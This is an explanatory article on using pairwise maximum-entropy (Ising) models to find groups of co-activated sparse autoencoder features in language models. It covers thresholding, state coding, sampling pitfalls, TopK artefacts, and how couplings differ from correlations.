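# Pairwise maximum-entropy (Ising) models for finding groups of co-activated features in neural networks

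## Neural network features and why groups of them matter

A pairwise maximum-entropy model is a probability distribution over the on/off states of many units. It is fitted only to how often each unit is on and how often each pair is on together, and otherwise assumes as little structure as possible. Physicists know the same formula as the Ising model of magnetism. A unit can be a nerve cell in a recording, a neuron in an artificial network, or a feature extracted from such a network by a sparse autoencoder. The method came from neuroscience, where Elad Schneidman and colleagues fitted it to nerve cells in the retina in 2006. It reached sparse autoencoder features in 2026, when Bhalla, Fel and colleagues used it in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* to sort a language model's features into groups.

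How far to trust the method depends on whether a model built only from pairs can find groups of features that really belong together in the network. It also depends on what the model misses, since a dependence among three or more units may not appear in any single pair.

### Activations and distributed representations

An artificial neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on one number, its activation. A layer's activations for one input, listed in a fixed order, form an activation vector, which is a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and every token has its own vector at every layer. Researchers often take this vector from the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer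 adds its output. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the residual stream vector has 4,096 entries. Strictly speaking, these entries are coordinates and not neurons, but the vector is still a point in a space with one axis per entry.

Neural networks are hard to read partly because their neurons mostly don't stand for one concept each. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, gives the example of a neuron that might fire for a city's name in one context and for a date or a piece of program code in another. A concept can also be spread across several neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, who looked for neurons that detect particular properties of text. Removing one French-detecting neuron raised the prediction error of a model with 70 million parameters by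 8%. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, removing such a neuron raised it by only 0.2%, so the larger model presumably handles French mostly through other neurons. In another case, the sum of three neurons' activations identified a compound word almost perfectly, although individual neurons of this kind also responded to unrelated phrases.

In a distributed representation, each concept is spread over many units and each unit serves several concepts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the same layer can also contain neurons with one clear meaning.

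The usual explanation for neurons with several meanings is superposition, meaning that the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. If each concept has its own direction in activation space, that many directions cannot all be perpendicular, so reading off one concept also picks up a little of the others. This interference does little harm as long as few concepts are present at once. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a neuron with several meanings does not by itself prove superposition. For example, two neurons can represent one concept along the direction (1, 1) and another along (1, −1). Each neuron then responds to both concepts, even though the directions are perpendicular and there are no more concepts than dimensions.

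### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a small separate network that learns, from a large store of activation vectors, to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The encoder takes an activation vector x and produces one number for every dictionary entry:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here W_enc and b_enc are learned weights and offsets, and σ is a function that sets most of the numbers to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

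x̂ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The directions d₁, d₂ and so on make up the dictionary. A feature is one dictionary entry, with a direction and an activation value on each input. It is on for a given input when that value is above zero. Many papers call this a "latent" and keep "feature" for whatever the network itself represents. That distinction is sound, because training doesn't guarantee that the two match.

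Dictionaries are large. Bhalla and colleagues trained dictionaries of 32,768 and 65,536 features for Llama's 4,096-entry vectors. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024).

Training aims to keep x̂ close to x while turning on few features, and these aims conflict. To keep few features on, early SAEs used a penalty on the sum of the activation values. This penalty turns features off, but it also shrinks the values of those that stay on, which makes the reconstruction worse. Three newer rules avoid this problem by controlling which features are on without penalizing their activation values.

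Gao and colleagues used TopK, which keeps the k largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero. Every input therefore has the same number of active features, whether it is a dense technical sentence or a blank line.

In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) let the number of active features vary between inputs. They kept the n × k largest values across a batch of n inputs, so that k became the average number per input. In their trained model, some tokens had a single active feature and others had more than 80. Many of the tokens with the fewest active features were the marker that opens a text, which carries little information. After training, they replaced the batch rule with one fixed threshold for all features, so that a token's active features would not depend on the rest of the batch.

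JumpReLU gives every feature its own learned threshold, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained the thresholds with a penalty on the number of active features. With this method, researchers can't set that number directly and have to adjust the weight of the penalty until they get the number they want.

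*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes both BatchTopK and JumpReLU as state of the art. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses public JumpReLU dictionaries of 16,384 features, of which about 10 to 20, or roughly one in a thousand, are on at a time.

### Why a single feature can mislead

Some concepts, such as temperature, vary by degree rather than being simply present or absent, but an SAE can represent them only with straight directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) explains why one such concept tends to use many dictionary entries. If two entries together represented a two-dimensional concept, such as position on a circle, both would have to be active whenever the concept was present, and each would add to the sparsity penalty. The penalty is lower when many entries point to different parts of the circle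 and only about one is active at a time.

Trained dictionaries look something like this. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account from the company behind the Llama study, shows features that cover the temperature range in Llama-3.1-8B. A feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end, and one labelled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments" fires at the other. Someone reading the labels one by one would take them for two topics. The two features should also rarely fire together, so a method that looked only for joint firing would miss that they belong to one scale. For calendar years, Bhalla and colleagues found some features that respond to the last digit, and so fire every ten years, and others that respond to the decade. Neither kind is enough on its own to identify a year such as 1974.

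Each concept is also spread across many features. Bhalla and colleagues reconstructed each concept from a growing set of features, adding at each step the one that explained the most of what remained. The reconstruction kept improving well past the number of dimensions the concept occupies. They also compared SAEs of different designs. Individual features matched poorly between SAEs, but the SAEs agreed closely on inputs drawn from a single concept. I think the best argument for studying groups is that they persist across SAEs, which single features often don't.

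Days of the week are the standard example, but a trickier one. Engels and colleagues grouped dictionary entries that point in similar directions and found the seven days arranged in order around a circle, in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the arcs between the days represent times of day, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved an early-layer activation around the circle in equal steps, the model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Naming a clock time in the prompt moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. The days behave like seven separate states arranged on a circle. Temperature is therefore a safer example of a continuous concept, though a "Wednesday" feature is still easiest to interpret alongside the features for the other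 six days.

A feature can also fail to fire on inputs that fit its label. Shi and colleagues describe a feature in the model Gemma-2-2B that fires on words beginning with S but not on "short". A second feature, specific to that word, carries the information about its first letter instead. Researchers call this absorption. It follows from the same pressure towards sparsity, because activating only the specific feature is sparser than activating both.

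A plausible-looking cluster of related features still needs testing, because it may not reflect anything in the network. Shi and colleagues also report a test on artificial data with two underlying features, where a random dictionary of 1,000 entries scored better on the training objective than the best dictionary of two. The objective alone can therefore produce many similar features. Sets of active features are also less orderly than expected. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, reasoned that adding "yellow" to "shovel" should add features and remove none, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Instead, they found a substantial mismatch between how much such a change matters to people and how much it alters the active set.

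### Measuring dependence

Grouping features by their behaviour requires measuring how the state of one depends on the states of others. Suppose that, out of 100 tokens, feature A is on for 20, feature B is on for 20, and both are on for 12.

**Correlation** measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. If A and B were unrelated, B would be on in a fifth of A's 20 tokens, so they would fire together on 4 tokens instead of 12. As a share of all tokens, the excess is 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08. Dividing this by the product of the two standard deviations, 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, gives a correlation of 0.5.

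A correlation can come from the SAE rather than the text. Bolik and colleagues point out that under TopK, one feature turning on forces another off. If exactly k features are on for every input, each feature's covariances with all the others (covariance is the 0.08 above, before the division) must add up to minus its own variance. If that total were spread evenly over the 32,767 other features, each covariance would be close to zero, but the spread may be uneven.

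Two units are **conditionally independent** given a third if they are statistically independent whenever the third's state is fixed. Suppose unit A represents rain, B umbrellas and C weather reports. In 100 tokens where C is on, A is on in 80, B in 80 and both in 64, as expected by chance (80% of 80). In 100 tokens where C is off, A is on in 20, B in 20 and both in 4, also as expected by chance. Across all 200 tokens, A and B are on together 68 times against an expected 50, a correlation of 0.36 that comes entirely from C. A pairwise model that includes all three units can assign no direct link between A and B. If C is missing from the data, the model has to link A and B.

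**Entropy** measures how uncertain an outcome is. It is the sum of p log₂(1/p) over all possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each outcome, and its unit is the bit. A feature that is on half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, like a fair coin toss. A feature that is on 20% of the time, like A or B in the first example, has an entropy of only 0.72 bits, because guessing "off" is right 80% of the time. If A and B were independent, their joint entropy would be twice that, 1.44 bits, but it is actually 1.29 bits because knowing one helps to guess the other.

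**Kullback-Leibler divergence** measures how far a model's probabilities q are from the true probabilities p. It is the sum of p × log₂(p/q) over all outcomes, and it is zero only when p and q agree on every outcome. For A and B, the true probabilities of "both on", "only A", "only B" and "neither" are 0.12, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.72. A model that treats the features as independent gives 0.04, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.64. The divergence is 0.15 bits, the same as the gap between the two entropies above. The order of p and q matters, since swapping them changes the divergence from 0.153 to 0.148 bits.

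A model of two features becomes exact once it includes the rate of joint firing, because the two firing rates and the joint rate determine the probabilities of all four on/off combinations. With three or more features, the model can match every pair exactly and still differ from the full distribution. The divergence between them then measures how much the pairs leave out.

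## Turning activations into on/off patterns

A pairwise model describes units that are either on or off, but a neuron or feature can take a range of values, so researchers have to convert each value to on or off before fitting the model. They also have to decide how to write the two states as numbers, which tokens to sample and which units to include. These choices affect the couplings, the numbers that the model assigns to pairs of units, so some apparent structure in the network can come from how researchers prepared the data.

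### Setting the threshold

The obvious threshold for an SAE feature is zero, which Bhalla and colleagues also use. The same threshold suits neurons with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando Monsonis and Nalmpantis, 2024) studied models with up to 66 billion parameters using only this on/off state.

After training, a BatchTopK SAE applies a fixed threshold, θ, which *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) estimates from training statistics. A cutoff of zero therefore counts a feature as on only if its activation exceeded θ, so an SAE with a different θ would produce different patterns from the same text.

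Residual stream entries and brain-scan signals can be negative as well as positive, so zero has no special meaning as a threshold. In *Energy landscape analysis based on the Ising model*, Masuda, Islam and colleagues (2024) describe the median as a common threshold, which makes every unit on about half the time, and allow the mean when the values aren't too skewed. *Energy landscape analysis of neuroimaging data* (2016) uses the mean and describes the threshold as arbitrary. The median rule would fail on SAE features. A feature that is active on one token in a thousand has a median of zero, and Masuda and colleagues count a value equal to the threshold as on, so the feature would count as on for every token.

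### What on/off states leave out

An on/off state doesn't record how strongly a feature is active, and a threshold at zero counts even the weakest activations as on. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, note that many SAE features make sense only when strongly active. In a close relative of the SAE, they found a feature whose stronger activations came from documentation inside Python code, while its weaker ones came from all sorts of text.

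Quirke and colleagues also trained SAEs whose features could only be 0 or 1. These damaged the language model's predictions more than ordinary SAEs did when substituted into it. Their most frequent feature was on for over half of all tokens, whereas no feature in the ordinary version was on for more than a tenth. The researchers suggest that information usually held in weak activations probably moved into these very frequent features. Thresholding an SAE after training can't move that information into other features, so it is lost.

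On/off patterns lose information when a unit has more than two meaningful levels. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a unit with three distinct values, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. Other units have activations that grow steadily as the text goes on. On/off patterns also lose detail about continuous quantities such as temperature. If two neighbouring features overlap, their relative strengths can indicate a value between them, but their on/off states show only that both are on.

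There are also arguments for dropping activation strength. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that strength has no natural unit, because doubling a feature's direction and halving its activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Strengths are comparable only if the SAE fixes the lengths of its directions, but a threshold at zero gives the same on/off states either way. *Energy landscape analysis of neuroimaging data* cites earlier work by the same group, in which a pairwise model of on/off brain signals predicted the brain's anatomical connections better than methods that used the continuous signals, and adding a third level didn't help. This supports using on/off states for brain scans, but it is little evidence about features that are zero almost all the time.

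Thresholding can also add dependencies that the original activations lack. *An analytically tractable model of neural population activity* (2010) considers neurons that fire when correlated Gaussian inputs cross a threshold. The inputs depend on each other only in pairs, but the on/off patterns contain higher-order correlations that a pairwise model lacks. According to a 2018 review, *Modeling the correlated activity of neural populations*, the importance of this difference is still debated. For three such neurons with thresholds at the median, the three-unit term is zero because flipping every state leaves the probabilities unchanged. Units that are rarely on lack this symmetry. A three-way dependence among on/off features is therefore weak evidence that the network itself combines those features.

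### A model that keeps the values

Tran, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Energy Landscape Model for Analyzing Brain State Transitions*, responded to these losses by modelling brain-scan signals without a threshold. They fixed each region's mean and each pair's covariance and otherwise maximized entropy, as the pairwise model does for on/off units. With continuous values the result is a Gaussian distribution. Apart from a constant, its energy, which is lower for more probable states, is

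E(x) = ½ (x − m)ᵀ S (x − m)

where m lists the means and S is the inverse of the covariance matrix. An entry of zero in S means that two regions are conditionally independent given all the others.

This energy is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point, so Tran and colleagues had to combine several Gaussians into a mixture to represent several brain states. The energy of an on/off model can have many separate low points.

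They compared the mixture with an on/off model on simulated signals with 6 to 14 variables and 3 to 5 known states. When the signals switched between Gaussian regimes, which suits the continuous model, the mixture was better at locating the states and at estimating how often each occurred and the switches between them. On simulated oscillators, which suit the on/off model, the mixture was better only at locating the states. The mixture also had the advantage of being given the true number of states, while the on/off model had to determine its own number.

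Tran and colleagues then used scans of 20 brain tumour patients to predict their mental performance after surgery. For working memory, energies from one brain network scored 0.94 with the continuous model and 0.67 with the on/off model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gain is large, but the sample is very small. The continuous model also doesn't carry over directly to SAEs, because their feature values are mostly zero and never negative. Bhalla and colleagues rejected a Gaussian model for SAE features for this reason.

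### Two ways to write the states

The pairwise model assigns every on/off pattern s an energy

E(s) = −Σ h_i s_i − Σ J_ij s_i s_j

where the second sum runs over pairs. The field h_i sets unit i's own tendency to be on, and J_ij is the coupling between units i and j. Physicists usually write on as +1 and off as −1, while statisticians often prefer 1 and 0. The 0/1 coding has the convenience that a product such as x₁x₂x₃ equals 1 only when all three units are on.

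To convert between them, substitute s = 2x − 1:

h_i s_i = 2h_i x_i − h_i

J_ij s_i s_j = 4J_ij x_i x_j − 2J_ij x_i − 2J_ij x_j + J_ij

The terms without an x shift every pattern's energy equally and so don't affect the probabilities. Collecting the rest gives

0/1 coupling = 4J_ij

0/1 field = 2h_i − 2 Σ_j J_ij

Features A and B from the earlier example are both on for 12 tokens in 100, each on alone for 8, and both off for 72. In the +1/−1 coding, each field is −0.45 and the coupling is 0.65. In the 0/1 coding, each field is −2.20 and the coupling is 2.60. Both versions give the same four probabilities. Switching between codings can change the sign of a field but never the sign of a coupling. For example, a unit with a field of 0.1 and couplings that add up to 0.5 in the +1/−1 coding has a field of −0.8 in the 0/1 coding.

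*Interpreting the Ising Model* (Haslbeck, Epskamp and colleagues, 2018) explains how fields and couplings differ in meaning between 0/1 and +1/−1 coding. A 0/1 field is the log-odds that a unit is on when all the others are off. For example, among the 80 tokens without B, A is on for 8 and off for 72, so its field is ln(8/72) = −2.20. A +1/−1 field averages over the other units' states. The 0/1 field is easier to interpret for SAE features because most of the other features are usually off. A positive 0/1 coupling favours "both on" over the three other combinations, whereas a positive +1/−1 coupling favours "both on" and "both off" equally.

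The choice of coding matters when the couplings change but the fields don't. Haslbeck and colleagues simulated ten units with all fields at zero and raised every coupling from 0 to 0.2. The average number of units that were on rose with 0/1 coding but stayed at five with +1/−1 coding. With +1/−1 coding, the units increasingly switched on or off together.

The coding can also affect the fit. Many fitting methods penalize large couplings, and a penalty suited to one coding must be rescaled by a factor of four to suit the other. Haslbeck and colleagues warn that software which tries only a limited list of penalties may therefore select different models for the two codings. Bhalla and colleagues define their states as +1/−1 in the main text, but their appendix uses the sign of the activation, which gives 0 or 1 for values that are never negative. Comparing coupling sizes with theirs therefore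 requires knowing which version the code uses.

### Sampling tokens

The fit ignores the order of the samples, so shuffling them gives exactly the same model, as Masuda and colleagues note. But dependence between neighbouring tokens affects how far to trust the model. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in *Priors in Time* that the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation vector, so consecutive tokens repeat much of the same information.

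Treating tokens as independent draws is especially misleading for rare features. Two unrelated features that are each on for one token in a thousand should both be on for about one token in a million. But a single long document on a topic that involves both might contain 30 such tokens, which would be overwhelming evidence of a coupling if they were independent draws.

Even weak dependence between tokens in the same document can make a feature's estimated firing rate much less precise. If documents have n tokens each and a feature's states within a document have an average correlation r, the variance of the estimate is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be for independent tokens. With 1,000 tokens per document and r = 0.01, this factor is about 11, so a million tokens give roughly the precision of 91,000 independent ones.

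Error bars should come from resampling whole documents, and each document should go entirely into either the fitting data or the test data. Splitting tokens at random would put nearby tokens in both sets and make the model look better than it is. Tran and colleagues took a similar precaution with their scans by cross-validating on blocks of time.

Position in the text can also create correlations between unrelated features. Two features that both become more common later in a text will be correlated across the pooled tokens, even if they are unrelated at every single position. Lubana and colleagues found that activation vectors occupy more dimensions later in a text and that their correlations over time change with position. It also makes sense to leave out the token that marks the start of each text, as Quirke and colleagues did when they scored their features.

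### Choosing the units

A dictionary of 32,768 features has about 537 million pairs, so it makes sense to leave out units that the data provide little information about. The clearest cases are dead units, which never turn on in the sample. Voita and colleagues found that more than 70% of neurons were dead in some layers of OPT-66B, a language model from Meta. Without a penalty, the best-fitting field for a dead unit is minus infinity, and its couplings could be anything.

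The same problem can affect a pair of units even when neither is dead. If two units never fire together, an unpenalized fit pushes their coupling towards minus infinity, however small the sample. Two unrelated features that each fire on one token in a thousand should fire together only 0.1 times on average in 100,000 tokens, so the absence of joint firings is almost no evidence of a negative coupling. Requiring a minimum firing count for each unit helps, but the expected number of joint firings is a better guide to which couplings the data can support.

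Very dense features are harder to deal with. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues studied features that are on for more than 10% of tokens in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025). To test whether these features were an accident of training, they took the model's activations, removed the directions that the dense features span, and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features did not have this effect, so the dense ones seem to reflect something in the network.

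Many dense features come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, representing the two ends of one line. Such a pair would tend to get a strong negative coupling simply because the SAE needs separate features for positive and negative values. Other dense features track the position in a sentence or paragraph, or stay on through long stretches about one subject.

Dropping dense features leaves fewer parameters to fit, but it can also hide a common cause of other features' activity. For example, if a feature for the start of a sentence is missing, the model may link every pair of features that tend to fire there. A sensible compromise is to keep dense features in the fit, so that the other couplings account for them, but leave them out when forming groups.

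### What TopK forces

When a TopK SAE turns on exactly k of its c features for every token, each feature's covariances with the others sum to the negative of its own variance. If all features are alike, each of the other c − 1 features contributes equally to this total, so every pair has a correlation of −1/(c − 1), regardless of k. This correlation is about −0.00003 for the 32,768 features of the smaller Llama dictionaries and about −0.002 for the 512 features that Bhalla and colleagues used in their tests on artificial data.

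These correlations look negligible partly because each feature is rarely on. Once one feature is on, only k − 1 places remain for the other c − 1 features. With k = 4 and c = 512, two features fire together 25% less often than they would by chance. With k = 64 and c = 32,768, the shortfall is only 1.6%. So the effect can matter in a small artificial test but be minor in a large dictionary, as long as it is spread fairly evenly.

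TopK also rules out most patterns. With k = 4 and c = 512, it allows about 2.8 billion of the roughly 10¹⁵⁴ ways to set 512 units on or off. The standard theorem that a zero coupling means conditional independence requires every pattern to have a positive probability. Bhalla and colleagues state this condition, but their artificial tests used TopK, which violates it.

If exactly k features must be on, every pair of features is dependent given the rest, whatever the features represent. Suppose we know the states of all but two features, and k − 1 of those are on. Exactly one of the remaining two must then be on, so the state of one determines the state of the other. Modelling only part of the dictionary relaxes this constraint, because the number of features that are on in that part can vary.

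For Llama, Bhalla and colleagues grouped features from a BatchTopK SAE, which fixes only the average number of features on per token and so avoids the exact limit on each token. But variation in this number between tokens can itself produce correlations. If 64 features were on per token on average and all were independent, the count would have a standard deviation of about 8. A larger standard deviation means that the average covariance between pairs is positive, because some tokens turn on more features of every kind. The fields are the same for every token, so a pairwise model can account for this only through its couplings.

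## The pairwise maximum-entropy model

N on/off units have 2^N possible patterns, and a complete description of their activity would give the probability of each one. Ten units have 1,024 patterns. A hundred have about 10³⁰, and no recording or body of text is long enough to estimate that many probabilities. A pairwise model starts from only the N firing rates and the N(N − 1)/2 rates at which pairs fire together, or 55 numbers for ten units.

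When the states are +1 and −1, averages are more convenient than rates. If unit i is on for a fraction r_i of the tokens, the average of s_i is 2r_i − 1. The average of s_i s_j is the share of tokens on which units i and j match minus the share on which they differ. Features A and B from the earlier example match on 84 tokens in 100 and differ on 16, so the average of their product is 0.68. Together, these averages contain the same information as the rates.

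Fifty-five numbers can't determine 1,024 probabilities, so many distributions fit the same data. This already happens with three units. Suppose each unit is on half the time and each pair is on together for a quarter of the tokens. Every distribution of the form

P(s) = (1 + a s₁s₂s₃) / 8

with a between −1 and 1 fits these measurements. The share of tokens with all three units on could be anything from zero (a = −1) to a quarter (a = 1).

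### Why choose the greatest entropy

The pairwise model is the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that fit the measurements. In the three-unit example, this means a = 0, which makes all eight patterns equally likely and gives an entropy of 3 bits. With a = 1, only four patterns occur and the entropy is 2 bits. Choosing a = 1 would mean assuming a rule about all three units for which the pair measurements give no evidence.

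*Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (Meshulam and Bialek, 2024) bases the general argument for maximizing entropy on a result by Claude Shannon. He showed that only entropy meets a few natural conditions for a measure of the information gained from learning an outcome. A distribution with less entropy than the measurements allow contains information about the patterns that didn't come from the measurements.

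This is an argument against assuming extra structure, but it doesn't show that such structure is absent. Most distributions have plenty of it. In *Statistical Dark Matter*, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026) drew distributions over on/off units at random and found that synergy increasingly dominated them as the number of units grew. Synergy is statistical structure present in three or more variables together but not in any smaller subset of them. As Liardi and colleagues acknowledge, it is unknown whether real systems resemble random distributions in this respect.

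The maximum-entropy model is therefore best treated as a hypothesis that firing rates and pairwise co-activation rates are enough to predict all other patterns of joint activity. It makes these predictions without further fitting, so checking them against the data can show that they are wrong. In the three-unit example, it predicts that all three units are on together for an eighth of the tokens.

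### Deriving the energy function

Maximizing entropy subject to fixed averages is a standard problem for Lagrange multipliers. The method adds each constraint to the quantity being maximized, multiplied by an unknown number. Write m_i for the measured average of s_i and m_ij for that of s_i s_j. The quantity to maximize is

−Σ P(s) ln P(s) + Σ h_i [Σ P(s) s_i − m_i] + Σ J_ij [Σ P(s) s_i s_j − m_ij] + λ [Σ P(s) − 1]

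The first term is the entropy, here with natural logarithms. The sums inside the brackets run over all patterns, and each bracket is zero when P meets the constraint. The last constraint makes the probabilities add to one. Now treat the probability of each pattern as a separate variable and set the derivative with respect to it to zero:

−ln P(s) − 1 + Σ h_i s_i + Σ J_ij s_i s_j + λ = 0

Solving for P(s) gives

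P(s) = exp(−E(s)) / Z, where E(s) = −Σ h_i s_i − Σ J_ij s_i s_j

The constants λ and 1 are the same for every pattern, so they only set the normalizing constant. This is the partition function Z, the sum of exp(−E) over all patterns.

The fields and couplings are the multipliers for the constraints, with one field for each firing rate and one coupling for each pair. Without the pair constraints, only the fields would remain and the units would be independent. A constraint on how often three units are on together would add a term with the product of their three states. Meshulam and Bialek point out that adding a constraint adds one term to the formula but generally changes the multipliers of all the other terms.

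A zero derivative doesn't by itself prove that P has the greatest entropy. To see that it does, take any other distribution Q with the same averages. The energy is a weighted sum of the terms s_i and s_i s_j, so its average is the same under Q as under P. Since ln P(s) = −E(s) − ln Z, the average of ln P(s) is also the same under both. It follows that

entropy of P − entropy of Q = Σ Q(s) ln(Q(s)/P(s))

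The right-hand side is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from Q, which is positive unless the two are identical, so P is the only maximum. If Q is the true distribution, the difference in entropy equals the amount of structure not captured by the rates and pairs.

The fields of features A and B are both −0.45, and their coupling is 0.65. The energy E is 0.25 with both on, 0.65 with only one on and −1.55 with both off. Applying exp(−E) gives 0.78, 0.52 and 4.70. The sum over all four patterns is Z = 6.52, counting 0.52 twice because either feature can be the one that is on. Dividing each value by Z recovers the original probabilities of 0.12, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.72.

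### Statistics, not wiring

The model's vocabulary comes from magnets, where the energy is physical and the couplings are forces between atoms. Masuda and colleagues call the energy here "a purely mathematical construct". The model has no physical temperature either. Nguyen, Zecchina and Berg (2017) explain in *Inverse statistical problems* that a temperature would only rescale all the fields and couplings together, so it can't be inferred from data and researchers set it to 1.

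Meshulam and Bialek warn that it would be "a disaster" to conclude that the modelled system is in thermal equilibrium. The distribution describes patterns at single moments, and infinitely many rules for moving from one pattern to the next would produce the same distribution.

A coupling between two features summarizes how they vary together across a body of text, and a different body of text could change it. It is not a connection between them. J_ij has the same value in both directions, whereas Nguyen and colleagues note that connections between nerve cells generally differ by direction. Two unconnected cells can also fire together because an unrecorded third cell drives both. The distinction is even clearer for SAE features, because the encoder computes each feature from the activation vector and has no connections between features.

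In some other work, the same formula does describe a network's wiring, so the two uses are easy to confuse. *A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks* (2025) derives an Ising model from the weights of a feedforward network, so its couplings represent the network's connections. The couplings are also the connections in Hopfield networks, a classic model of memory. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (Hohm, 2026) treats Hopfield networks together with Boltzmann machines, a related type of network with random units, because both have this energy function. A model fitted to activations has the same mathematical form, but it does not describe how the network computes those activations.

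### One unit given the others

Calculating the probability of a whole pattern requires Z, a sum over 2^N terms. The probability of a single unit's state, with all the other states known, doesn't. Only some terms in the energy contain s_i, and they can be written as −s_i H_i, where

H_i = h_i + Σ J_ij s_j

and the sum runs over all the other units. Switching unit i from off to on changes the energy by −2H_i. All the other terms, and Z, cancel from the ratio of the two probabilities:

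P(s_i = +1 | others) / P(s_i = −1 | others) = exp(2H_i)

The two probabilities add to one, so

P(s_i = +1 | others) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(h_i + Σ J_ij s_j)))

When feature B is on, H for feature A is −0.45 + 0.65 = 0.20, and the probability that A is on is 0.6. This matches the data, in which A is on for 12 of the 20 tokens where B is on. When B is off, H is −1.10 and the probability is 0.1, or 8 of 80 tokens.

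This is the formula for a logistic neuron, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds an offset and passes the result through an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Each unit therefore behaves like a neuron that receives the states of all the other units, with weights 2J_ij and offset 2h_i. This is also the formula for logistic regression, and the pseudo-likelihood fitting method uses it to avoid computing Z.

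The balance between a unit's own field and the influence of the other units depends on how many units the model includes. Schneidman, Berry and colleagues fitted models to groups of retinal cells of different sizes in *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population* (2006). A cell's own field mattered most in small groups. In larger groups, the fields were weaker on average while the couplings stayed about the same size, so the combined influence of the other cells grew. A unit's field therefore depends on which other units are in the model.

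### What a zero coupling means

By the conditional formula, the log-odds that unit i is on, given the states of all the other units, are 2H_i. Switching unit j from off to on changes these log-odds by 4J_ij, whatever states the remaining units are in. In a pairwise model, units i and j are therefore conditionally independent given all the others exactly when J_ij = 0, which is known as the pairwise Markov property.

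The property extends to sets of units. In a graph whose lines connect every pair of units with a nonzero coupling, two sets are independent given the states of a third if every path between them passes through the third.

With finite fields and couplings, exp(−E) is never zero, so the model meets the condition that every pattern must be possible, even though TopK data don't. Bhalla and colleagues write that the nonzero couplings encode the conditional independence graph exactly. This is true of the fitted model, but it holds for the features themselves only if their true distribution is also pairwise. Otherwise, two features with zero coupling can still have a dependence that involves a third unit.

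For Gaussian variables, as in the continuous model of brain scans, zeros in the inverse covariance matrix mark conditional independence. This does not generally hold for on/off states, so inverting their covariance matrix is not a reliable substitute for fitting an Ising model, although it is much easier.

Loh and Wainwright (2012) show in *Structure estimation for discrete graphical models* that this shortcut can fail. They calculated the inverse covariance matrix for four on/off units with known couplings. When the couplings formed a chain, the matrix had zeros for exactly the pairs without a coupling. Closing the chain into a ring removed the zeros, even though two pairs still had no coupling.

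The shortcut fails because the correlation between two on/off units can change with the states of the others, so a single number from the inverse matrix can't capture it. For Gaussian variables, that correlation is the same whatever values the others take. Loh and Wainwright proved that the shortcut works for on/off units when the couplings contain no loops, and in some other special cases. But in general it gives the wrong answer even with unlimited data. The couplings among a large set of SAE features very likely contain loops.

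### Correlation without coupling

A small example shows how coupling and correlation can differ. Units A and B each have a coupling of 0.5 with unit C but none with each other, and all fields are zero, so every unit is on half the time. By the conditional formula, A is on with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73 when C is on and 0.27 when C is off. A therefore matches C 73% of the time and differs 27% of the time, which gives a correlation of 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46, or tanh(0.5).

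B behaves the same way. A and B match when both agree with C or both disagree with it, which happens with probability 0.73² + 0.27² = 0.61. They differ with probability 0.39, so their correlation is 0.21, or tanh(0.5)². In 1,000 tokens, they would be on together about 303 times instead of the 250 expected by chance. But among only the tokens where C is on, or only those where it is off, A and B are independent.

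A and B have no direct coupling, but their correlation of 0.21 is slightly higher than the 0.20 between two isolated units with zero fields and a direct coupling of 0.2. Ranking pairs by correlation would therefore put the uncoupled pair above the coupled one. More shared neighbours make the problem worse. If A and B had five neighbours like C, with no couplings among the neighbours, their correlation would be 0.79.

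Tkačik, Schneidman and colleagues (2009), in *Spin glass models for a network of real neurons*, argue that indirect paths will always be the main source of correlation in a highly interconnected network. They describe a coupling as the part of a correlation that remains after removing these paths' contributions. Schneidman and colleagues give a real example from a model of ten retinal cells. Two cells had a coupling of only −0.02 but a correlation of 0.11. Both were strongly coupled to a third cell, with couplings of 0.52 and 0.70.

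Leaving C out of the model creates a coupling of 0.22 between A and B, as in the umbrella example. So when Bhalla and colleagues say that their couplings capture direct interactions between features, "direct" only means that no other feature in the fitted set accounts for the dependence.

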